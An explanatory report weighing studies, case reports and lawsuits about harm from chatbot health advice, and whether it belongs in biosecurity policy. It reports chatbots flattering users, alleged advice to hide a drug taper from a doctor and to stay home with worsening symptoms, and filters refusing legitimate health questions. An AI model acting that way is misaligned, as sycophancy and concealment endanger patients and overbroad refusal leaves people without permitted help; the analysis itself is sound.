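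In the best-known result, ChatGPT Health judged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses) to be less urgent than they were, each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to seek care, though it sent none of them to the emergency department. It did best on cases of intermediate urgency.

The 64 responses came from only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. They did not fail equally:

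| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 (16%) |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

The last row comes from a supplementary test of textbook emergencies. Including it lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies among its users, because the researchers chose the illnesses rather than sampling them from real conversations. The study does show that the product repeatedly failed on one serious condition. In the asthma case, it identified the patient's rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

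Reassurance from friends or family also affected the advice. In cases where two adjacent levels of care were both reasonable, 13.3% of recommendations shifted with reassurance, compared with 3.3% without it. Nearly all of the shifted recommendations stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable. The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, but they had too few errors to rule one out.

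The most troubling result concerned suicidal patients, for whom ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis line. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to a patient who described suicidal thoughts and a specific method, but in none after the researchers added normal blood test results to the same account. Only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts triggered it, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for those who had. Blood tests have no bearing on the danger in such a case, so this failure is hard to defend even if one disputes the triage scores.

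### Did the letters cause the failures?

OpenAI objected that people do not use ChatGPT Health this way. According to Medical Economics, a spokesperson said the company built it for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for one-time answers to a single prompt.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested part of that objection. The original prompts forbade clarifying questions, told the model to rely only on the information in the message and required a letter. The researchers gave five leading models an asthma case of their own, once with the four letters and once with freedom to answer in words:

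| Model | Recommended emergency care by letter | Recommended it in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

For three of the models, requiring a letter answer caused good advice to be recorded as a failure. This is further reason to doubt that the 52% figure measures the advice patients receive.

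The critics' title nevertheless claims more than their results support. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia. When they used Mount Sinai's actual prompts, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, even with the lettered answer choices, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 asthma prompts. Removing the original instructions helped some models and made others worse. Across all 17 of the critics' scenarios, which AI models had written under a doctor's direction, plain messages raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%.

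Ramaswamy and colleagues also argue that their test was lenient, because real people leave out symptoms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that in a real conversation the model can ask about them. The Oxford transcripts support both points. People did leave out information, and conversation recovered some of it, but in more than half of the incomplete cases it did not.

Newer models do better on some vignettes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports 150 answers to questions about breathing problems from each of three chatbots. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. On the high-risk questions, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. These rates are far below 52%, but this study also involved no patients, and even an 8% rate would be poor for a service that people consult when they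 can't breathe.

### What the advice leaves out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined whole treatment plans, not just triage. The researchers started with 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist at Stanford for advice, and altered the details to protect the patients. For each case, specialists rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. An AI model could potentially cause harm by recommending a harmful action or omitting a necessary one.

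Twenty language models and four AI tools built for clinicians made errors that could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The clinical tools, which search medical references before answering, made the fewest severe errors.

The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. A patient with no access to a specialist might be better off with a mediocre model than with no advice. The most common serious mistake is leaving something out, which also limits what a company can achieve by making its chatbot more cautious.

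An error counted as severe if all three raters considered its potential consequences severe, assuming someone treated the model's plan as complete, which most primary care doctors would not do. The automated grader was also strict and could count a step as omitted if the model only implied it. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up.

That benchmark tested the models without human users, but the researchers also ran a randomized study with 101 American doctors. Each doctor wrote plans for six of the cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The doctors did better with AI, but still worse than many AI systems alone. They exchanged fewer than two messages with the model per case on average and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had included all of those suggestions, they would have scored higher than they did and higher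 than the model. Medical training therefore does not remove the second loss that the Oxford trial found among the public, although the doctors, unlike the public, did benefit from using AI.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's own evidence is more favorable. HealthBench, which it released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 physician-written grading criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. A response might gain points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, or lose them for answering confidently when the question needed more context. An AI model grades the responses.

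Scores have risen quickly. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford trial, scored 32.0% and the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 67.2%. On a harder subset, they scored 0% and 46.2%, respectively.

Models also outscore doctors on OpenAI's tests. On HealthBench Professional, a later version of HealthBench for clinical work, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0, while answers by physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, in Becker's Physician Leadership, points out that the test has a much higher share of hard conversations than usual and that OpenAI graded its own products.

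OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a more convincing comparison, in which one group of physicians wrote answers to health questions and another group rated them alongside the models' answers. The raters preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's answers and found that it missed fewer warning signs than the physicians did. This model is available to free users. The comparison is reasonable for a person whose alternative is to write to a doctor, though doctors would normally examine the patient.

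In HealthBench, the model under test replies to a prewritten conversation, with no live user. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for AI models, notes that most HealthBench conversations are synthetic, although physicians specified the situations. A high score shows that the model responds well to what the imaginary patient has said and, in some cases, that it asks for missing information. It doesn't show whether a real person would have mentioned the important symptom or followed the advice, so we can't calculate from the rise in scores from 32% to 67% how many people got the right care.

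Automated grading adds some doubt to test results. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. But *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes using a panel of AI judges, cites research in which different models hardly agreed on absolute scores. AI graders are probably better at answering narrow questions, such as whether an answer mentions an ambulance, than at rating how harmful an answer is overall. The same paper cites a review in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions to be unsafe.

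### GPT-4o in Kenyan clinics

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from Nairobi, where clinicians used AI while treating real patients. Penda Health runs primary care clinics staffed largely by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics. About half of the clinicians had a tool called AI Consult.

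AI Consult runs in the background and checks the electronic record each time the clinician finishes a part of it. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one comes with advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert marks a safety problem, such as an unnecessary antibiotic or missing vital signs. The clinician has to read a red alert before going on, but still makes every decision.

Independent physicians reviewed the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that, without AI, the reviewers found diagnostic errors in roughly a third of visits and treatment errors in more than half. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool, since the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from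 45% to 35%.

AI Consult used GPT-4o, which failed to help the public in the Oxford trial. The two studies measured different things, but comparing them suggests that a model's usefulness depends heavily on how people use it. In Nairobi, a clinician examined the patient and recorded the findings, so GPT-4o did not depend on a layperson to know which symptoms mattered. The tool gave advice without being asked, and the clinician could judge that advice. Clinicians had to press a button to consult an earlier version. They used it in only about 60% of visits, and many ignored correct advice.

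In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewers saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, which may account for some of the apparent improvement the reviewers found.

Safety reports included no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. But iAfrica reports that two patients died during the study, and that both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts. Penda and OpenAI both had an interest in a good result, and their employees ran the study, but independent physicians did the rating.

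### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In October 2026, Microsoft published a comparison between AI and doctors in *Science* and announced it in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, works through a simulated case step by step, asking questions and ordering tests, each with an estimated price, before it commits to a diagnosis. It simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and challenge one another.

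The main test used 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The results appear in a Korean news report by 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*:

| | Very hard cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Physicians with reference materials | 36% | 47% |
| Physicians without them | 22% | Not reported |

An earlier, 2025 version of the research reported scores of 85% for the system and 19.9% for doctors. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that those doctors could not use search engines or textbooks, or consult colleagues. The new study partly addresses this criticism by including physicians who had reference materials. The materials raised physicians' score by more than half, but the system still got more than twice as many cases right.

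The physicians were generalists, and a hospital would normally refer such cases to specialists or a team. 박 attributes this objection to the technology site TechCrunch. The physicians did better on the emergency cases, which are closer to daily work, but still trailed by 33 points.

This is good evidence that an AI system can outperform generalists at diagnosis from complete and accurate information. But no one used the system in the test, and a simulation answered its questions. A real patient may be frightened, forget what happened or misunderstand a question. MAI-DxO chooses its own questions, which might prevent the first loss in the Oxford trial, but it also relies on tests that a patient at home cannot order. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would fare better. Microsoft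 is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

### From a wrong answer to an injury

The studies based on written cases measured steps that can lead to injury rather than injury itself, because no one in them was ill.

| Study | Who used the model | What it can show about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Members of the public, imagining they were ill | Whether people choose the right care more or less often than without a chatbot |
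| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Nobody | Which emergencies the model misjudges in a fixed format |
| Wu and colleagues, benchmark | Nobody | How bad the result could be if someone followed the plan exactly |
| Wu and colleagues, physician study | Clinicians, with written cases | Whether doctors' plans improve |
| HealthBench | Nobody | Whether the answer meets physicians' standards |
| Korom and colleagues | Clinicians, with real patients | Errors in care, and large differences in recovery |
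| Microsoft's study in *Science* | Nobody | How often the system reaches the wrong diagnosis |

Bad triage advice injures someone only if the person follows it, would otherwise have sought care sooner, and is harmed by the delay. Suppose 10,000 people with medical emergencies consult a chatbot, and 500 of them receive advice to wait. If half follow it, 250 people wait. If 150 of those would otherwise have gone to the hospital, and the delay does lasting damage to one in ten of them, the advice has caused 15 injuries.

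The chatbot may also have prevented some injuries. If it persuaded 300 people who would have stayed at home to go to the hospital, and one in ten of them avoided lasting damage, it prevented 30. With the same 5% error rate, it would then have reduced injuries by 15 overall. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an error rate alone is not enough to judge whether a chatbot does more harm than good. A study also has to find out what people would have done without the chatbot. Of these studies, only the Oxford trial did this for members of the public.

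Measuring injuries directly would take a very large trial. By the formula given earlier for the laboratory trial, confirming a difference as small as the one in the Nairobi follow-up calls would take about 24,000 patients in each group, which is more than half the visits in that study. If using a chatbot raised the rate of serious harm from one person in 10,000 to two, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to detect the increase. Few researchers could recruit that many, but a company with hundreds of millions of health users could give a new feature to a random half of those who consented and track what happened to both groups. Without such a trial, serious injuries will most likely come to light one at a time, through doctors' case reports, lawsuits and the news.

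## Reported injuries and whether chatbot health advice is a distinct harm

In the best-known case report, a 60-year-old man spent three weeks in a hospital with bromide poisoning after consulting ChatGPT about a substitute for table salt. Since then, news reports and lawsuits have linked chatbots to delayed treatment and several deaths. Whether these injuries amount to a new kind of harm depends partly on how chatbots differ from the sources people used before.

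### The bromide case

According to *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the man came to the emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His blood chloride reading was high, but large amounts of bromide falsely raise the reading on the hospital's test. A separate test measured his bromide at 1,700 milligrams per liter, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

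When he improved, the man explained that he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to remove chloride from his diet as an experiment. For three months he replaced salt with sodium bromide he had bought online. He said he had read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride.

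The blood level leaves little doubt that the man was poisoned. But the doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so they do not know whether he mentioned food or received a warning. They think ChatGPT probably described the substitution for another purpose, such as cleaning. They inferred from the timing that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide. The answer included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know.

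Their test makes the man's account plausible. It also suggests that the answer may have been correct about chemistry, and that he applied it to his diet. A doctor would probably have asked what the substitute was for. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI's spokesperson responded by pointing to the company's terms, which tell users not to rely on its output as their only source of information.

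### A mini-stroke and two cancers

A Swiss case is better documented because the doctors obtained part of the chat log. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a man in his sixties who had double vision after a heart procedure. The specialist who had performed it called the symptom harmless but told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if it came back. When it did, the man suspected a stroke and hoped ChatGPT would give him a reason to stay home. He asked whether visual disturbances were possible after the procedure. ChatGPT said they were, advised him to tell his doctor and added that they usually went away.

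He stayed home and called an ambulance about 24 hours later, after a third episode. He had suffered a transient ischemic attack, or mini-stroke, and recovered fully. When Saenger and colleagues asked directly whether the symptom could be a stroke, ChatGPT urged immediate care. The title's claim that ChatGPT "caused" the delay is too strong, since the man was looking for reassurance and ignored the advice to contact a doctor. But ChatGPT's answer helped him disregard a specific instruction to seek care.

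Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle, put off treatment for a slow-moving leukemia. The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), a republished New York Times article, reports that he had become convinced he had a rare complication that the treatment would worsen. His oncologist saw no sign of the complication. Riley relied partly on a report from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and read papers it cited. A researcher whose work appeared in the report could not recognize its summary of his findings and thought some of the percentages were made up.

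Riley eventually tried the treatment, but by then he was too frail to continue. He died in December 2025, and leukemia was among the official causes of death. His son, who writes a newsletter about AI, does not think AI killed his father. Decades of chronic illness had made Riley skeptical of doctors, and he might have refused treatment anyway.

The evidence is thinner for Warren Tierney, a 37-year-old Irishman who asked ChatGPT about a sore throat. It reportedly told him cancer was unlikely, and months later he learned that he had late-stage cancer of the esophagus (OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025)). Cancer is an unlikely cause of a sore throat at 37, so the advice may have been statistically right when he first asked. The danger was in continuing to rely on it as the symptoms persisted. Tierney told the Daily Mail, as quoted by Futurism, that he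 had perhaps relied on ChatGPT too much.

### The lawsuits

At least three lawsuits against OpenAI make allegations about physical-health advice from GPT-4o, which the company retired from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died of an overdose in 2025 after taking alcohol, the sedative Xanax and kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects. Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT’s Advice Led to Son’s Overdose Death* says that ChatGPT refused to advise him on kratom in 2023 but that, according to his family, it later often advised him on doses and combinations. It allegedly kept advising him after recording that he had a serious drug problem, and allegedly did not tell him to get urgent help on the night he died. A lawyer for the family says ChatGPT never warned that the combination could be fatal (Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT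 Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*), although Gizmodo's account of the complaint says it did warn that such mixtures could be dangerous.

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, survived a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs, in July 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* reports his claim that ChatGPT played down his worsening symptoms for months, encouraged him to stay in his recliner and described staying home as a form of worship. Doctors said his immobility probably made the clots worse. He accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that blaming a chatbot for someone's entire medical decision is an oversimplification.

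The most recent suit, from October 2026, concerns Bowen Wan, who died at 31 after stopping her epilepsy medicine. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* says that ChatGPT allegedly planned for her to reduce her dose to zero over about 25 days and advised her not to tell her doctor. The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The drug's US label generally calls for withdrawal over at least two weeks, so the length of the plan may not have been the problem. The alleged advice not to tell her doctor is more serious, because a doctor who knew could have warned her about seizures or offered another drug.

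Nelson's family and Winters want a court to halt ChatGPT Health. Both injuries happened in 2025, before OpenAI launched that product. A halt would not by itself stop people from asking ordinary ChatGPT the same questions.

### ECRI's ranking

ECRI, a nonprofit patient safety organization in the United States, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. Sudden loss of access to electronic systems ranked second, and substandard or fake medical products ranked third. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* explains that patients and clinicians increasingly use chatbots that are not validated for healthcare or regulated as medical devices.

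ECRI also tested some chatbots itself. It asked one whether a surgical team could place a return electrode, which carries electric current safely out of the body, over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly approved the placement, which could burn the patient. Surgical staff would ask this kind of question, so the ranking covers mistakes by professionals as well as by people at home.

ECRI ranks health technology hazards using surveys of its members, published research, device tests and incident investigations, according to Blum in *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care*. *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*, from the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts patient safety agency, explains that ECRI puts the most urgent hazards first, "not necessarily those known to cause the most frequent or severe incidents". The chatbots' first place is therefore a warning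 from people who study medical accidents and is not based on a count of injuries. ECRI also left out products designed for health, such as ChatGPT Health.

### Confidence and agreement

People who see chatbot advice as a distinct harm first point out that a chatbot responds to one person's account, usually in a confident tone, while a web page about headaches addresses everyone who has one. CLL Society, a patients' group for the type of leukemia Riley had, argues in *Meet a New More Dangerous Doctor than Dr. Google* (2026) that AI is more dangerous than Google because it creates a false impression of authority by quoting or misquoting research.

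In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants could not tell AI answers from doctors' answers. They rated even inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' and said they would act on them. Because participants did not know which answers came from AI, the study shows that bad answers can be persuasive, but not that people trust them more because a chatbot wrote them.

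Polls differ on how far people trust chatbots. The health policy organization KFF (2026) found that 69% of Americans who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it at least a fair amount for health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. In a Gallup poll, PBS reported, only about a third of recent users trusted its accuracy, roughly a third distrusted it and the rest neither trusted nor distrusted it. Gallup's middle option probably explains some of the gap. Only 4% of users trusted it strongly, according to Raynes and Maese in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*. The public therefore does not believe whatever a chatbot says, though people can act on an answer without trusting it much, especially if it is the answer they wanted.

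The second argument is that chatbots tend to agree with a user's mistaken belief. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after finding the model too agreeable and flattering. If the allegations are true, Winters and Wan received months of encouragement in one case and praise for declining a blood test in the other, which no search engine offers. The Swiss patient got his reassurance by asking a single leading question. ChatGPT Health also showed this tendency in the Mount Sinai triage test, where its advice shifted more often when a relative offered reassurance.

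These cases don't establish how often chatbot health advice causes injury. GPT-4o was also unusually prone to flattery, so cases involving it may overstate the problem in current models. But developers can train models to contradict users more often, so excessive agreement is a fault in the product that a warning in the terms of use does little to fix.

### Delayed care and repeated errors

Delaying proper treatment can be more dangerous than following a chatbot's advice. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, told Michigan Public (2026) about a patient whom an AI had advised to try ivermectin, a drug for parasites, against testicular cancer. He thought the drug would probably do no harm, but going without proper treatment for a treatable cancer would. Wachter is nonetheless optimistic about AI in medicine.

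About 16% of American adults told KFF that they had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to seek medical care. Of those who used it for physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor. The other 42% did not necessarily delay care, since many health questions don't require an appointment.

West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* includes a better survey question, about whether AI advice had kept people from seeing a provider they "otherwise would have seen". Raynes and Maese estimate that about 14 million adults had skipped a visit after using AI. That figure includes people who correctly learned that a rash would clear up by itself, and it leaves out people whom a chatbot persuaded to see a doctor.

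The last argument for a distinct harm is that a flaw in a popular model can affect everyone who asks a similar question, while a careless doctor misadvises only their own patients. If the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week got one answer apiece, and one answer in a million led to a serious injury, 300 people would be seriously injured each week, or more than 15,000 a year. The injury rate is invented, but the calculation shows that a model could be safe for nearly every user and still injure many people.

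A popular website also gives every reader the same mistake, but that mistake is public, so a doctor can find it and complain. A chatbot's mistakes are harder to find because they occur in private conversations and their wording varies. However, a developer that finds one can correct it for all users at once, which no one can do across a whole profession.

### Compared with a web search

The main argument against treating chatbot health advice as a distinct harm is that people looked up their symptoms long before ChatGPT and still do. In KFF's poll, 68% of adults had sought health advice from a search engine in the past year, compared with 32% from AI and 80% from a health professional. Search results can include AI summaries, so the search and AI groups are hard to separate.

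Comparisons of health advice from chatbots and the web depend on what researchers measure. Physicians in *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* rated ChatGPT's written answers as more correct, and less often harmful, than those of experienced physicians on a web forum. In the Oxford trial, however, chatbot users did no better than people using ordinary sources. Together, the two studies, whose models are now old, suggest that a chatbot can write a better answer than the web offers and still not help its user more.

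The bromide case suggests a difference between search engines and chatbots that such averages miss. The man's own reading had turned up only advice about sodium, perhaps because no sensible source discusses how to replace the chloride in food. Finding nothing useful in a search is sometimes a hint that the question is strange, but ChatGPT apparently gave him an answer. The web still contributed, since he bought the bromide online, and doctors have reported other recent cases of bromide poisoning from supplements and sedatives.

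Social media, another alternative, is hardly safer. A later KFF poll found that only 36% of people who use it for health information follow up with a doctor at least most of the time.

### People with no doctor to ask

Opponents of strict limits also point out that many users have no doctor, which is true of a sizable minority. Among the AI health users KFF surveyed, 19% said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for using AI, as did about a third of those with household incomes below $40,000. The share who said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment was 18% overall and 38% among users under 30.

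Most users (65%) wanted a quick answer, and 28% used a chatbot because they had received test results before they could discuss them with anyone. Most chatbot users can therefore probably reach a doctor, though not when they want one. In West Health (2026), more than half of recent users said they turned to AI before or after seeing a doctor.

A refusal would mostly leave these people less informed at their appointments, but someone who cannot afford an appointment may get no advice at all. When Stanford researchers scored treatment plans, giving no advice did worse than every AI system. The refusal Nelson received in 2023, however, was probably safer than the advice he allegedly received later. How much harm a refusal does depends on the question, so these cases justify neither a general ban on health advice nor a general permission.

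The strongest of the four arguments for a distinct harm is that chatbots can agree with a user's mistake over months of conversation. Previously, few sources other than family and friends could do this. The other three problems, confident errors, delayed care and mass repetition, already existed on the web in weaker forms.

### What users would otherwise have done

Suppose 10,000 people have an illness that needs prompt care, and all of them consult a chatbot. It wrongly reassures 20% of them, so 2,000 people delay care and the rest seek it. One delay in 20 causes a lasting injury, so 100 people are injured. The table varies what the same people would have done without the chatbot. All the rates are invented.

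| Without the chatbot, all 10,000 would have | Delays without it | Delays with it | Change in lasting injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called a doctor | 500 | 2,000 | 75 more |
| Searched the web | 2,500 | 2,000 | 25 fewer |
| Waited to see what happened | 5,000 | 2,000 | 150 fewer |

In general, if *N* people are ill, *c* is the share who delay after using the chatbot, *a* the share who would have delayed anyway and *h* the chance that a delay causes injury, the change in injuries is

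*N* × *h* × (*c* − *a*).

Real users differ in what they would have done without the chatbot. If 20% would have called a doctor, 60% searched and 20% waited, the chatbot prevents a net 30 injuries (15 − 15 − 30 = −30). If 60% would have called a doctor, 20% searched and 20% waited, it causes a net 10 (45 − 5 − 30 = +10). The chatbot's advice and error rate are the same in both cases.

A developer could therefore make the balance worse without changing the model, by promoting it to people who already have good care. The calculation leaves out the money and appointments used when a chatbot needlessly sends healthy people to a doctor.

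Among the real cases, the Swiss patient had the clearest alternative to the chatbot's advice, since his specialist had told him to seek care if the symptom returned. It is impossible to know what Riley would have done without the Perplexity report. If he would have refused treatment anyway, the report was wrong but changed little.

### Does it belong in a biosecurity policy?

Mistaken health advice has little in common with help for a biological attack beyond the subject matter.

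| | Help with a biological weapon | Mistaken health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | One event could kill thousands of people or more | Usually one person per error, sometimes fatally |
| Frequency | No completed attack publicly linked to a chatbot | Several reported injuries and deaths, true number unknown |
| Intent | The user means to hurt people | The user usually wants to get well |
| Victim | Other people | Usually the user |
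| Remedy | Withhold the answer, vet users and watch for abuse | Ask about missing facts, correct mistakes and direct people to care |

The strongest reason for separate policies is that the two harms need different remedies. A biosecurity team that took over health advice would bring tools made for withholding answers, which can interfere with patients' questions, as happened with Fable 5's launch filter. The expertise differs too, since a virologist who can recognize a dangerous experiment may know little about how frightened people describe chest pain. Catastrophe rules also define harm in a way that suits weapons. Under California's SB 53, casualties are counted only within a single incident, so a thousand separate deaths after bad advice would not qualify. Extending such a law to cover those deaths would make its definition less useful, because the definition is useful for being narrow.

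The argument for a single framework is that the same company sets both biosecurity and medical-content policy for the same model, and each policy affects the other. A stricter toxin filter may protect the public from a poisoner but also keep a worried parent from getting a good answer. If one team counts only prevented attacks and another counts only medical errors, neither counts the answer the parent didn't get. Small injuries across hundreds of millions of users could also add up to more expected harm than a very unlikely attack, so severity alone isn't enough to weigh the two risks.

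Incident databases already group different harms under one heading, with mixed results. The OECD's monitor classifies Tierney's late diagnosis as an AI incident because misleading advice allegedly contributed to it. But the OECD marks that explanation as AI-generated, and the entry presents it as settled even though no published chat log confirms it. A useful common register would record whether anyone had seen the conversation, what else could explain the injury, and what the person would probably have done without the chatbot's advice. These questions also apply to suspected weapons cases.

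A shared account of harms with separate controls would probably be better. Weapons rules would keep their own thresholds and vetting, while clinicians would set the standards for health answers. Before a company tightened a biology filter, it would have to estimate how many health questions the change would divert and what the people asking them would do instead.
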